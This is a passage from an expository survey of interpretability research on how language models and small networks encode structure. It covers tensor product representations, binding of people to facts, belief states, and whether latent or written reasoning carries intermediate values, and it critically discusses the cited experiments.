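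| dogs chase cats | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (4, 1) |

The first column of each sum is (3, 4), which is "cats" plus "dogs". The second column contains only the object, so it differs between the two sentences and gives them different codes.

*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a role by multiplying the sentence's matrix by a vector **u** whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. For the subject, **u** = (1, −1), and multiplying the first sentence's matrix by it gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is "cats". For the object, **u** = (0, 1), which gives (1, 3), or "dogs". Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

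If the affine map preserves enough information, we can also unbind the final code after undoing **b** and **W**. These steps are linear apart from the fixed offset, so together they form a linear probe. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) built probes this way from a single fitted tensor product. These probes largely matched the accuracy of separately trained ones.

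### An equation that a network could violate

A tensor product representation with left-to-right roles makes a prediction about the codes of different sequences. Write Q₁ for the contribution of the letter Q in first place, after multiplication by **W**. Then:

- code(QMZ) = Q₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + **b**
- code(QS) = Q₁ + S₂ + **b**
- code(VS) = V₁ + S₂ + **b**

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third leaves V₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + **b**, so

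code(QMZ) − code(QS) + code(VS) = code(VMZ).

A network that computes its codes in some other way need not satisfy this equation. Even a tensor product with positions numbered from the right generally violates it, because Q is third from the end in QMZ but second from the end in QS. If roles depend on the distance to both ends, the equation holds only for sequences of equal length.

Zhang and McCoy tested the equal-length version on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In a shortened example, code(2 1 7) − code(3 1 0) + code(3 5 0) should be close to code(2 5 7). The code closest to the result was that of the correct sequence in 99.2% of cases.

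This result supports the idea that the network adds up one contribution for each combination of number and position, but it doesn't show that the contributions are built from reusable parts. A network that stored an unrelated vector for every combination would satisfy the equation just as well. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to predict the codes of combinations they left out of the fitting.

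### Replacing a network's vectors with fitted ones

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large set of tests using a method called DISCOVER. The researchers choose a set of roles, then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, **W** and **b** until the tensor product's output is as close as possible to a network's own vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with the fitted ones and run the rest of the network. If it still produces the right output, the fitted vectors contain the information needed to produce it.

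Their simplest networks manipulated sequences of one to six letters. Given QMZVR, a network had to copy it, reverse it, or interleave letters from the two ends to get QRMVZ. The researchers trained ten networks for each task in each of four designs: a feed-forward network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. In the bottleneck transformer, the part that writes the output receives only one vector, which therefore has to encode the whole sequence.

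They fitted tensor products with five different sets of roles to each of the 120 networks, which makes 600 fitted models.

| Set of roles | Role of M in QMZC |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second |
| Right-to-left | third from the end |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it and two after it |
| Wickelroles | between Q and Z |
| Bag-of-words | the same as every other letter |

With bidirectional roles, the networks got the whole output right for over 99% of sequences on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and for 97.3% in the other. Bag-of-words roles did poorly on all three tasks, as expected, since all three depend on order. They did reasonably well when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

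The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the good fits. The 729 Wickelroles fit worse than the 21 bidirectional roles. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles have the same number of parameters, but left-to-right roles generally fit better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing.

But a good fit with bidirectional roles doesn't show that a network tracks both ends of a sequence. These roles contain all the information in the other two positional sets, so they would also fit a network that counted only from the left. Bidirectional roles also differ for each sequence length, so the fit is weak evidence that a network represents short and long sequences in the same way.

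### Sentence codes in seven language models

To study language models, McCoy and colleagues needed a hidden state that might contain a whole sentence. They chose the state of the full stop, the first token after all the words. They took it from five layers in each of seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

A separate transformer, the "unpacking model", learned to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's state alone. It perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of the more complex sentences without a mistake. The full stop's state therefore contains much of the word order.

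The researchers then gave the unpacking model fitted tensor products instead of the real states. With subject, verb and object as roles, it still unpacked the simple sentences perfectly, and with bidirectional roles, it did about as well on the lists as before.

For complex sentences, the researchers compared bidirectional roles with grammatical ones, such as "adjective describing the subject". Bidirectional roles did much better, possibly because the unpacking model had to output words in order. The researchers therefore trained new unpacking models to output the grammatical structure instead, but bidirectional roles still did best. The full stop's state seems to encode mainly word order, and an unpacking model can derive the grammar from that.

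Tensor products fit the hidden states less closely than they fit the outputs. Zhang and McCoy fitted them to the hidden states for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". They explained over 90% of the variance in embedding models but only somewhat more than 60% in language models. Only three words varied between the sentences, and a tensor product can give each word in each role its own contribution. So much of the remaining variance probably comes from interactions, where the effect of one word depends on the others.

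### Why the fitted vector can work better than the real one

For complex sentences, the unpacking model was often more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the real states it was trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 96% with the fitted vectors and 71% with the real states.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the real states follow a tensor product only approximately. Suppose one entry of the state averages 2 when the subject is "baker" and 1 when it is "captain", but the rest of the sentence can shift it by up to 0.8. The unpacking model learns to output "baker" when the entry is above 1.5, so it wrongly outputs "captain" when the subject is "baker" but the entry is 1.3. In the fitted vector, the entry is always 2 for "baker", so the unpacking model doesn't make this mistake.

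This explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the fitted vectors, which the researchers build from the correct words in the correct positions. If the model's own state had lost the order of the nouns, the fitted vector would restore it. The 96% therefore shows that the unpacking model can read a clean code of this kind, not that the language model's states contain 96% of the sentences.

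### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

An unpacking model may read information that the language model itself never uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore also replaced states inside GPT-OSS-20b and let it finish the task. They used six tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
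- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

GPT-OSS solved 76% of the logic problems and at least 94% of the problems in every other task. The researchers replaced its hidden states at every layer for all the tokens that varied between problems. With the best set of roles, accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

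In this set, each state contains its own token and all the earlier ones. An earlier token's role combines its own position with the current token's position. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the state for "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, within the state of the object noun". Sets of roles in which each state contained only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS's states must combine information about several tokens. Roles based on word order alone came close to the best set, particularly in the three grammar tasks.

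The experiment tests how GPT-OSS represents a problem rather than its answer. The fitted code is a sum with one contribution per token. No linear probe could read the product of two numbers, such as −6 and 3, from such a sum for every pair, because a product isn't one number's contribution plus the other's. So GPT-OSS must have been able to do the multiplication after the researchers replaced its states.

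The researchers claim only that the networks' vectors have the structure of tensor products, not that the networks calculate tensor products. Several other proposed codes for structured information are special cases of a tensor product followed by an affine map, so a good fit can't distinguish between them. The researchers also chose the roles themselves and used only tasks that a simple program could solve. It is still unknown whether the same structure appears in representations of ordinary text, where the roles are less clear.

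### Moving a word to another position

If a state is a sum of contributions, subtracting one and adding another should change only one part of the problem. For the sequence QMZ, subtracting Z₃ and adding U₃ should give the code for QMU. McCoy and colleagues made such edits with the contributions from their fitted tensor products, and the edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the answer that fitted the edited problem 90.3% of the time. The table shows some examples.

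| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Call a different Python function | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Edits that move an element are the most informative because they keep the filler and change only its role. For example, the researchers edited the hidden states for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that GPT-OSS responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

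These edits are less open to the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found in maps trained to make a swap succeed, because DISCOVER fits the vectors only to resemble the network's states, and the edits follow from that fit without further training. But the edits change every later token that should contain the moved word, so they come close to replacing the whole run with a run on the new sentence. When the researchers edited only the token itself, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving an element worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own token and to spread information about its position over many tokens.

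An edit might also work by shifting a word's place in the order without affecting the grammar. To test this, the researchers compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

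If only word order mattered, each edit would work on the other sentence too. For sentences with prepositional phrases, like these two, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. For sentences with relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time, so those edits depended partly on word order.

### Combinations left out of the fitting

None of these results rules out a separate vector for each combination of filler and role. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, a tensor product can assign an independent vector to every combination, as a lookup table would. The fits to nouns in lists could do this because there were 300 different nouns and the filler vectors had 300 dimensions.

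McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted new tensor products on data that left out certain combinations, such as A in first place, and tested them on inputs that contained these. The network had seen the combinations in training. If it builds its codes from reusable parts, the vector for A, fitted on other positions, and the vector for first place, fitted on other letters, should together predict the code for A in first place. There would be no basis for this prediction if the network stores each combination separately.

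Even without any shared parts, the output could sometimes be right by elimination. Suppose the sequence is AMCDQW, and the data used for the fit never had A, C or D in these places. The network could put M, Q and W in the right places and place the other three at random, which would be right one time in 3! = 6. With *n* unfamiliar combinations, the chance is 1/*n*!.

The fits clearly beat this standard for all the letter networks except the ordinary transformers that interleaved letters, and for all seven language models, apart from the first layer in some cases. But success depended on adding a penalty that favours filler and role vectors with few non-zero entries, which discourages the table-like solution. In tuning tests on three of the language models, with five unfamiliar combinations per input, accuracy rose from 0% without the penalty to 86–90% with it. The researchers also tested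 the method on artificial codes whose structure they knew. It generalised only when those codes used reusable parts, so the penalty doesn't create the effect by itself.

In tuning tests on GPT-OSS with two unfamiliar combinations per problem, accuracy was at least 94% for five of the six tasks but only 43% for arithmetic, below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing should score above 50% in arithmetic, because swapping two numbers that the model multiplies together doesn't change the result. Perhaps GPT-OSS represents a digit differently in each position. Or there may have been too little data to find the parts shared across positions, since there are only ten digits and the researchers withheld three of them from each position.

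Even where the codes have reusable parts, the network may fail on combinations that were absent from its own training. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce compositional codes only for the combinations it covers. Similarly, word vectors can satisfy "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" because training has adjusted all four vectors, but there would be no sensible vector for "queen" if that word had never appeared in training.

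### Squares and pieces on a board

Positions are easier to define on a game board than in a sentence. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, re-examined the transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes can read whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, but they need 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions to do so. The new probe instead learns one vector for each square, one for each kind of content, and a map from the hidden state to a matrix that binds the square vectors to the content vectors.

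The tensor product probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to a similar size with a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%, so ordinary compression doesn't fully explain the reduction. Edits based on either kind of probe changed the model's predicted moves as intended, with almost no errors.

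The 99% accuracy is weak evidence that the model builds its board codes from shared parts. In a control experiment, the researchers gave each combination of square and content its own random vector and added these vectors to make artificial board codes. These codes have no shared parts, but a tensor product probe also read them with 99% accuracy.

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. In the probe for the real model, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, well above the share in the control. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes. The model's states therefore reflect the layout of the board, but this doesn't show that the model represents squares and pieces separately. Lee and colleagues say they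 are not claiming that the model itself uses tensor products.

### Connecting people with facts about them

A tensor product puts all the bindings into one vector. A transformer can also store them separately, because each word has its own hidden state and attention can find the right one later. Each state then needs some kind of label that shows what it belongs to.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) looked for such labels in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A typical text said where each person came from and then where they lived now. For example, Sean came from Phoenix and lived in Perm, and Jose came from Austin and lived in Berlin. If Sean and Jose are the first two people mentioned, "Berlin" belongs to person 2 and fact 2. The researchers fitted a linear map from the states of words like "Berlin" to these two numbers. Two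 to five dimensions of the middle-layer states were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. When plotted in two dimensions, the states formed a grid with one cell for each combination of person and fact.

The researchers then moved the state of "Berlin" step by step across this plane. They asked for the answer by analogy ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?") so that the model couldn't just copy a matching phrase. The logit for "Berlin" was highest when its state was inside its own cell and fell gradually outside it. A continuous state can carry a discrete label in this way, because small errors don't matter as long as the state stays within the cell. Shifting the person or fact number in the question also made the model favour the answer that matched the new number.

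Disturbing the states within this plane reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. Eftekharizadeh's experiments showed that random directions are a weak control, and directions fitted to scrambled labels would be a stricter one. The labels also record the order of mention, not the meaning of the relation. If a text gave each person's residence before their birthplace, the cell for person 2 and fact 2 would hold a birthplace.

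### Where binding becomes unreliable

Labels based on order work less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They distinguish three ways to find a fact:

- The *positional* mechanism remembers which group in the list contains the answer.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the word in the question and takes the word bound to it.
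- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

The third is useful because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the state for "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a "Tim" state labelled with "tea", so an earlier step has to find a pointer to "Tim".

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers used patching to make them lead to different ones. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

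| What the copied state contains | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position "second group" | jam |
| The word "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups in the list, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, so the model represented position only approximately. The other two mechanisms were more precise and had more influence in the middle.

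Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combination with a formula for the logit of the answer in group *i*:

Y(*i*) = *w*ₚ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*].

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ varies with the position. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism, and the last two weights also depend on the position.

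The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against Gemma-2-2b's actual probabilities, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Assuming the model uses only the exact position gave a score of 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position while keeping the other two mechanisms lowered the score to 0.85.

These figures come from runs in which the mechanisms pointed to different groups. In an ordinary list, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can correct a vague position, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many facts the model retrieves from the middle of such a list. But when the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this may explain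 why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

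## Intermediate states as single values or probabilities

When a model looks up a fact in a long list, it often represents the position only approximately, spread over several neighbouring groups. Similarly, after the first step in a task with several steps, a hidden state could represent one definite intermediate value, such as 37, or several candidates with a probability for each. Which is better depends on the task.

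### A predictor that should stay undecided

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. A model sees the flips one by one and has to predict the next. The best method is to keep a probability for coin A and update it after each flip with Bayes' rule. After heads, the new probability is

P(A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

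If the second flip is tails, the probability becomes (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5. The chance that the next flip is heads is always 0.1 + 0.8 × P(A).

| Flips so far | Probability of coin A | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads, heads | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.9 | 0.82 |

An ideal predictor's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the coins at a given moment. With two coins, the belief state is a point on a line that has one coin at each end. With three coins, it is a point in a triangle that has one coin at each corner. Although the coins are discrete, the belief state lies between them. It moves closer to one coin as evidence builds up, but never reaches it.

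A predictor that stored only the more likely coin would do worse. After one heads and one tails, it would have to pick one coin, say A, and give heads a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.5. It also would not record how strong the evidence was. One heads and five heads both point to coin A, but a single tails should bring the probability of coin A back to 0.5 after one heads and leave it above 0.999 after five.

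### Belief states inside transformers

The person flipping the coins never switches between them, but the source in a *hidden Markov model* moves between several states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol from each one. We call these source states to distinguish them from a transformer's hidden states.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues published the first clear evidence that transformers encode belief states. They trained a small transformer on symbols from a process with three source states, then fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states to the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the source states. When plotted in a triangle with one corner for each source state, the mapped states formed the same fractal pattern as the ideal probabilities, although the model was trained only on the symbols.

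In some processes, this result is evidence of little more than that the model predicts well. In the coin example, the probability of coin A and the chance of heads are linear functions of each other. Training forces the model to produce the chance of heads, so a linear probe for the probability of coin A may have found nothing extra. A process is more informative if different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues tested such a process too, and found the belief states spread over several layers.

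It is much less clear whether models trained on ordinary text do something similar. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. The corners of one seemed to represent first, second and third person. A triangle alone is weak evidence of probabilities, because features that each respond to a different kind of text can also fill one. But if the position inside the triangle represents a set of probabilities, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test for positions near the corners, in the interior or both. None of three groups made from random features passed.

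The comparison with random groups is weak. Even if random groups passed as often as the real candidates, all three of them would fail about 23% of the time. They also contained 17 to 51 features, compared with 4 to 26 for the candidates, so the best single feature had more chances to win. Only the candidate for grammatical person also did well when Levinson steered the model towards its corners, scoring 0.42 against 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. Yet this candidate failed the prediction test in the interior of its triangle, where a mixture of probabilities should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

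A model might also narrow down its options from layer to layer. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares each intermediate state with a fixed collection of final states from many texts. A final state counts as a competitor if it is closer to the intermediate state than the text's own final state is. The average number of competitors falls over part of the network, but new ones also appear there, so the model isn't simply eliminating options. Closeness between vectors is not a probability, so a state with many competitors need not represent uncertainty.

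### Testing a proposed discrete state

Even if a model encodes probabilities, researchers may be able to describe it approximately as moving between a few discrete states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) presents a benchmark for such descriptions. The states should follow one another with the right probabilities, and putting the model into one of them should have the right effect on its output.

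The source has four states and six symbols. In the easy setting, three of the source states have a characteristic symbol that they emit 72 to 78% of the time. The medium setting makes the symbols less distinctive, and in the hard setting no source state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time. The test then works as follows:

1. Train five small transformers in each setting until their loss is within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal predictor's.
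2. Sort hidden states from the last layer into four clusters, and use the known labels to match each cluster to a source state.
3. On new sequences, count how often each cluster follows each other one, and compare these frequencies with the source's real transition probabilities.
4. Replace a hidden state with a cluster's average, and compare the model's predictions with the symbol probabilities of the matching source state.

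The table gives the third step's results as a KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Setting | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy setting, an untrained model did almost as well as the trained one, probably because the latest symbol nearly identifies the source state and dominates the hidden state even before training. Without the untrained model's results in the middle column, the easy setting would look like the best evidence for discrete states. Only the medium setting shows a clear benefit from training.

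The fourth step gave a similar picture. This table shows how far the model's predictions were from those of the intended source state.

| Setting | No replacement | Matching cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The choice of cluster mattered in the easy and medium settings, but in the hard setting the matching cluster worked no better than a wrong one. Because a cluster's average may be unlike any state the model normally produces, X also replaced hidden states with real ones from other sequences. Replacements from a different cluster changed the predictions more than replacements from the same cluster, by 0.227 in the easy setting, 0.072 in the medium and only 0.002 in the hard.

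X concludes that the benchmark provides no support for literal discrete states inside the models. This is unsurprising given the transition probabilities. No source state follows another, or itself, with a probability above 0.7, so even a predictor given the current source state could be at most 70% sure of the next one, which it needs to predict the next symbol. The fourth source state never has a probability above 0.25, so it is never the single most likely. Even in the easy setting, the ideal predictor's best guess at the source state is right only 55.7% of the time. A transformer that treated one source state as certain at each step would therefore predict worse than the models trained in X. The replacement test also targets a certainty that the ideal predictor never reaches, which helps explain why even the matching cluster left a gap of 0.323.

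The benchmark also weakens the linear-probe evidence for belief states. Probes could read the ideal probabilities from the trained models, but they did about equally well on untrained models. A probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well. The result may not hold for every process, since in the processes tested, the last few symbols contain nearly all the useful information.

### Values that the text already determines

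No amount of computation would let the ideal predictor identify the coin. But in 13 + 24 + 41, the text determines that the first two numbers add up to 37, so an ideal state would be at a corner, with all its probability on 37. If a model's hidden state still spreads probability over 36, 37 and 38, the model hasn't finished the calculation or can't do it exactly. The same applies to primality, since a number's digits determine whether it is prime.

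Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, looked for running totals in Qwen-72B, which can add several two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. At each plus sign, they trained small nonlinear probes to pick the total so far from ten possible values. In the later layers, accuracy was 100% at the second plus sign, then 99%, 74% and 62% at the next three, and 37% at the equals sign. Accuracy dropped much sooner when they widened the range of possible totals and required all three digits to be right.

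An accuracy of 37% could mean that the model holds a definite total that is often wrong, or only a rough range. Comparing the probe's mistakes with the model's own wrong answers would help distinguish these possibilities. In the first ten layers, the probes were still 75% accurate at the equals sign, but a nonlinear probe may compute part of the sum itself. These early readings also didn't change when the prompt instructed the model to ignore the sum and answer "apple", so they are little evidence of what the model uses.

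Chen and colleagues then stopped all later tokens from attending to the first two numbers, so that information about them could pass only through the second plus sign. The model still solved many sums of single-digit numbers, although its accuracy fell considerably. The state at the plus sign must therefore have contained enough information to continue the calculation, but it could have contained the two numbers separately instead of their total.

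A geography task provides better causal evidence for an intermediate value. Hong, Vasudeva and Sharan (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The right continuation is "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada. The prompt never mentions countries, so the model could either work out the country first or associate the city directly with the capital.

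The researchers patched the output of two attention heads from one kind of prompt into another. For example, the first prompt might match universities with calling codes and end with a Swiss university, while the second matches cities with capitals. The patch should push the model towards the Swiss calling code if the heads carry a finished answer, and towards Bern if they carry the country. In one such test, the capital of the first prompt's country moved into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and became its first choice more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. That capital was not the answer to either prompt, so the patch can't simply have copied an answer.

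This effect was strong with 20 worked examples in the prompt and weak with two. The experiment also doesn't show whether the heads always represent a single country. A city name found in two countries, such as Birmingham, would be a good test, because the ideal state would lie between the states for the two countries.

A state between two others can also represent an intermediate value rather than uncertainty. Hong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to infer a fixed offset from examples. After "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", it should add 4 and answer 6. The average hidden states for the different offsets lay almost exactly on a straight line. When the researchers moved a state part of the way from the smallest offset to the largest, the model usually added an offset in between. The midpoint between "add 1" and "add 7" would thus mean "add 4", whereas the midpoint between two coins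 means that either coin is equally likely. Researchers have to look at the model's output to tell whether a midpoint represents an intermediate value or uncertainty.

### Writing a value down

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to keep every value in its hidden states. Choosing a token turns any spread of probabilities into one symbol, which the model can read in later steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined when values form in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The nine models they tested, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, wrote out the steps and solved nearly every problem.

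They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token and layer. Before the models began to write, even the best probes identified B in only 29 to 67% of cases and A in 18 to 26%. Five of the nine models had the same figure for A, 17.8%, which suggests that the probes were guessing the most common digit. While the models were writing, the best probe for each variable reached at least 93% accuracy, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text.

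The lack of a single value is a defect only if the model needs that value for the next step. In this example, when the model has read only "A = 1 + B", the text doesn't determine B, so a spread over digits is correct. Once the model has read "B = 2 + 3", both values are determined, but it can delay the calculation until it writes the steps. Some values are never needed. When the researchers added an equation for a third variable that didn't affect the answer, no probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified its value more than 44% of the time.

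Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states with ones from other problems. Replacing the states at the written steps often changed the final answer, while replacing those at the original question had little effect. They conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. But they kept the text of the written steps fixed, and those steps repeat everything the model needs from the question. The model could therefore recover from a change to the question's states by using the written steps, whether or not it had relied on the question's states before.

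### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models reason without writing out their intermediate steps. In a design called Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This vector could in principle represent several candidate values at once, whereas a written digit gives only one. The vector could also contain no useful value, and the text would not show this.

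In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (June 2026), Chang, Bai and colleagues looked for structured reasoning in such vectors, using Coconut and a related design, CODI, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could turn the vectors into close approximations of the hidden states that a model produces at the end of each written step. The researchers conclude that the vectors are compressed but faithful versions of those steps. But they compared the map only with using the vectors unchanged. A map that always predicted the average end-of-step hidden state might also score well, because hidden states within a model often resemble each other.

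Their interventions give little support to the conclusion.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards a state linked to the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert all the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written steps from another problem | 95.0% |

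The models usually didn't need the vectors, since nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without them. The two targeted edits show that a vector can influence the answer, but the researchers chose those edits to do so. If the vectors contained a line of reasoning, replacing them with another problem's vectors should have changed many answers, as replacing the written steps did. Chang and colleagues used their findings to adjust the vectors during reasoning, which raised accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points.

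*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its vectors from whether those vectors contain reasoning about the current problem. It compares three systems that learn from images of written solutions. RoT uses continuous vectors, DLR takes its states from a finite set of codes, and CALR, the paper's own system, also uses continuous vectors. The table shows their accuracy on 300 arithmetic word problems.

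| Change | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% | 64.3% |
| States from another problem | 42% | 53% | 1.4% |
| The same states for every problem | 43% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Random states | 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| No states | 1% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Question hidden when answering | 2% | 1% | 61.9% |

RoT needed its vectors, but vectors from any other problem worked too. The vectors seem to signal that it is time to answer, and removing them may have hurt RoT simply because the resulting input was unlike anything in training. DLR's codes, by contrast, contained relevant reasoning, but the model didn't use them and worked from the question instead. A decoder could recover 53% of the arithmetic steps from the codes, compared with 13% when the researchers scored the same decoded text against a different problem. Making the states discrete didn't make the model use them, so a probe on DLR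 would have found intermediate values that played almost no part in its answers.

CALR's training addresses both problems. A separate decoder has to recover the answer and the written solution from the vectors alone, without the question, so the vectors have to contain what the answer depends on. The decoder recovered 74% of the arithmetic steps for the right problem and 7% for a different one.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether CALR calculates with its intermediate values. CALR produces 32 vectors in four blocks of eight, and each block depends on the earlier ones. Suppose one problem is to add 3 and 4 and then double the result, and another is to add 4 and 5 and then add 5 more. Both answers are 14, but the intermediate values are 7 and 9. If the second block carries the intermediate value, moving that block from the second problem into the first should make the model double 9 and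 output 18 instead of 14.

When the researchers made such a swap and had CALR regenerate the last two blocks, it gave the predicted answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. When they swapped the block only in the reader's input, without regenerating the later blocks, CALR gave the predicted answer in 0.8% of cases. If the two problems had the same intermediate value but different answers, CALR usually kept its original answer. The later blocks must therefore have used the intermediate value from the second block.

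This is good evidence that a continuous vector can carry a definite value from one step to the next, though the values may not be very exact. CALR solved 63.8% of ordinary word problems, compared with 81.2% for the same base model trained to write out its steps. When the problems used much larger numbers, the figures fell to 16.8% and 53.4%. Small errors in the vectors may build up from block to block, a problem that Altabaa and colleagues reduced by making states discrete. The swaps used only problems with one correct value at each step, so they don't show whether CALR can hold two possible values when the text leaves the value uncertain.

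## Whether such structure counts as symbolic

McCoy and colleagues replaced a model's hidden states with sums of filler-role products, and its answers stayed almost unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether such a model works with symbols, as a computer program does, or whether symbols only describe the task it solves. The disagreement goes back to a 1980s argument about human minds.

### The argument from systematicity

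In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a neural network. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and called this property *systematicity*. Similarly, a native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but someone who had memorised a phrase book might know how to say only the first.

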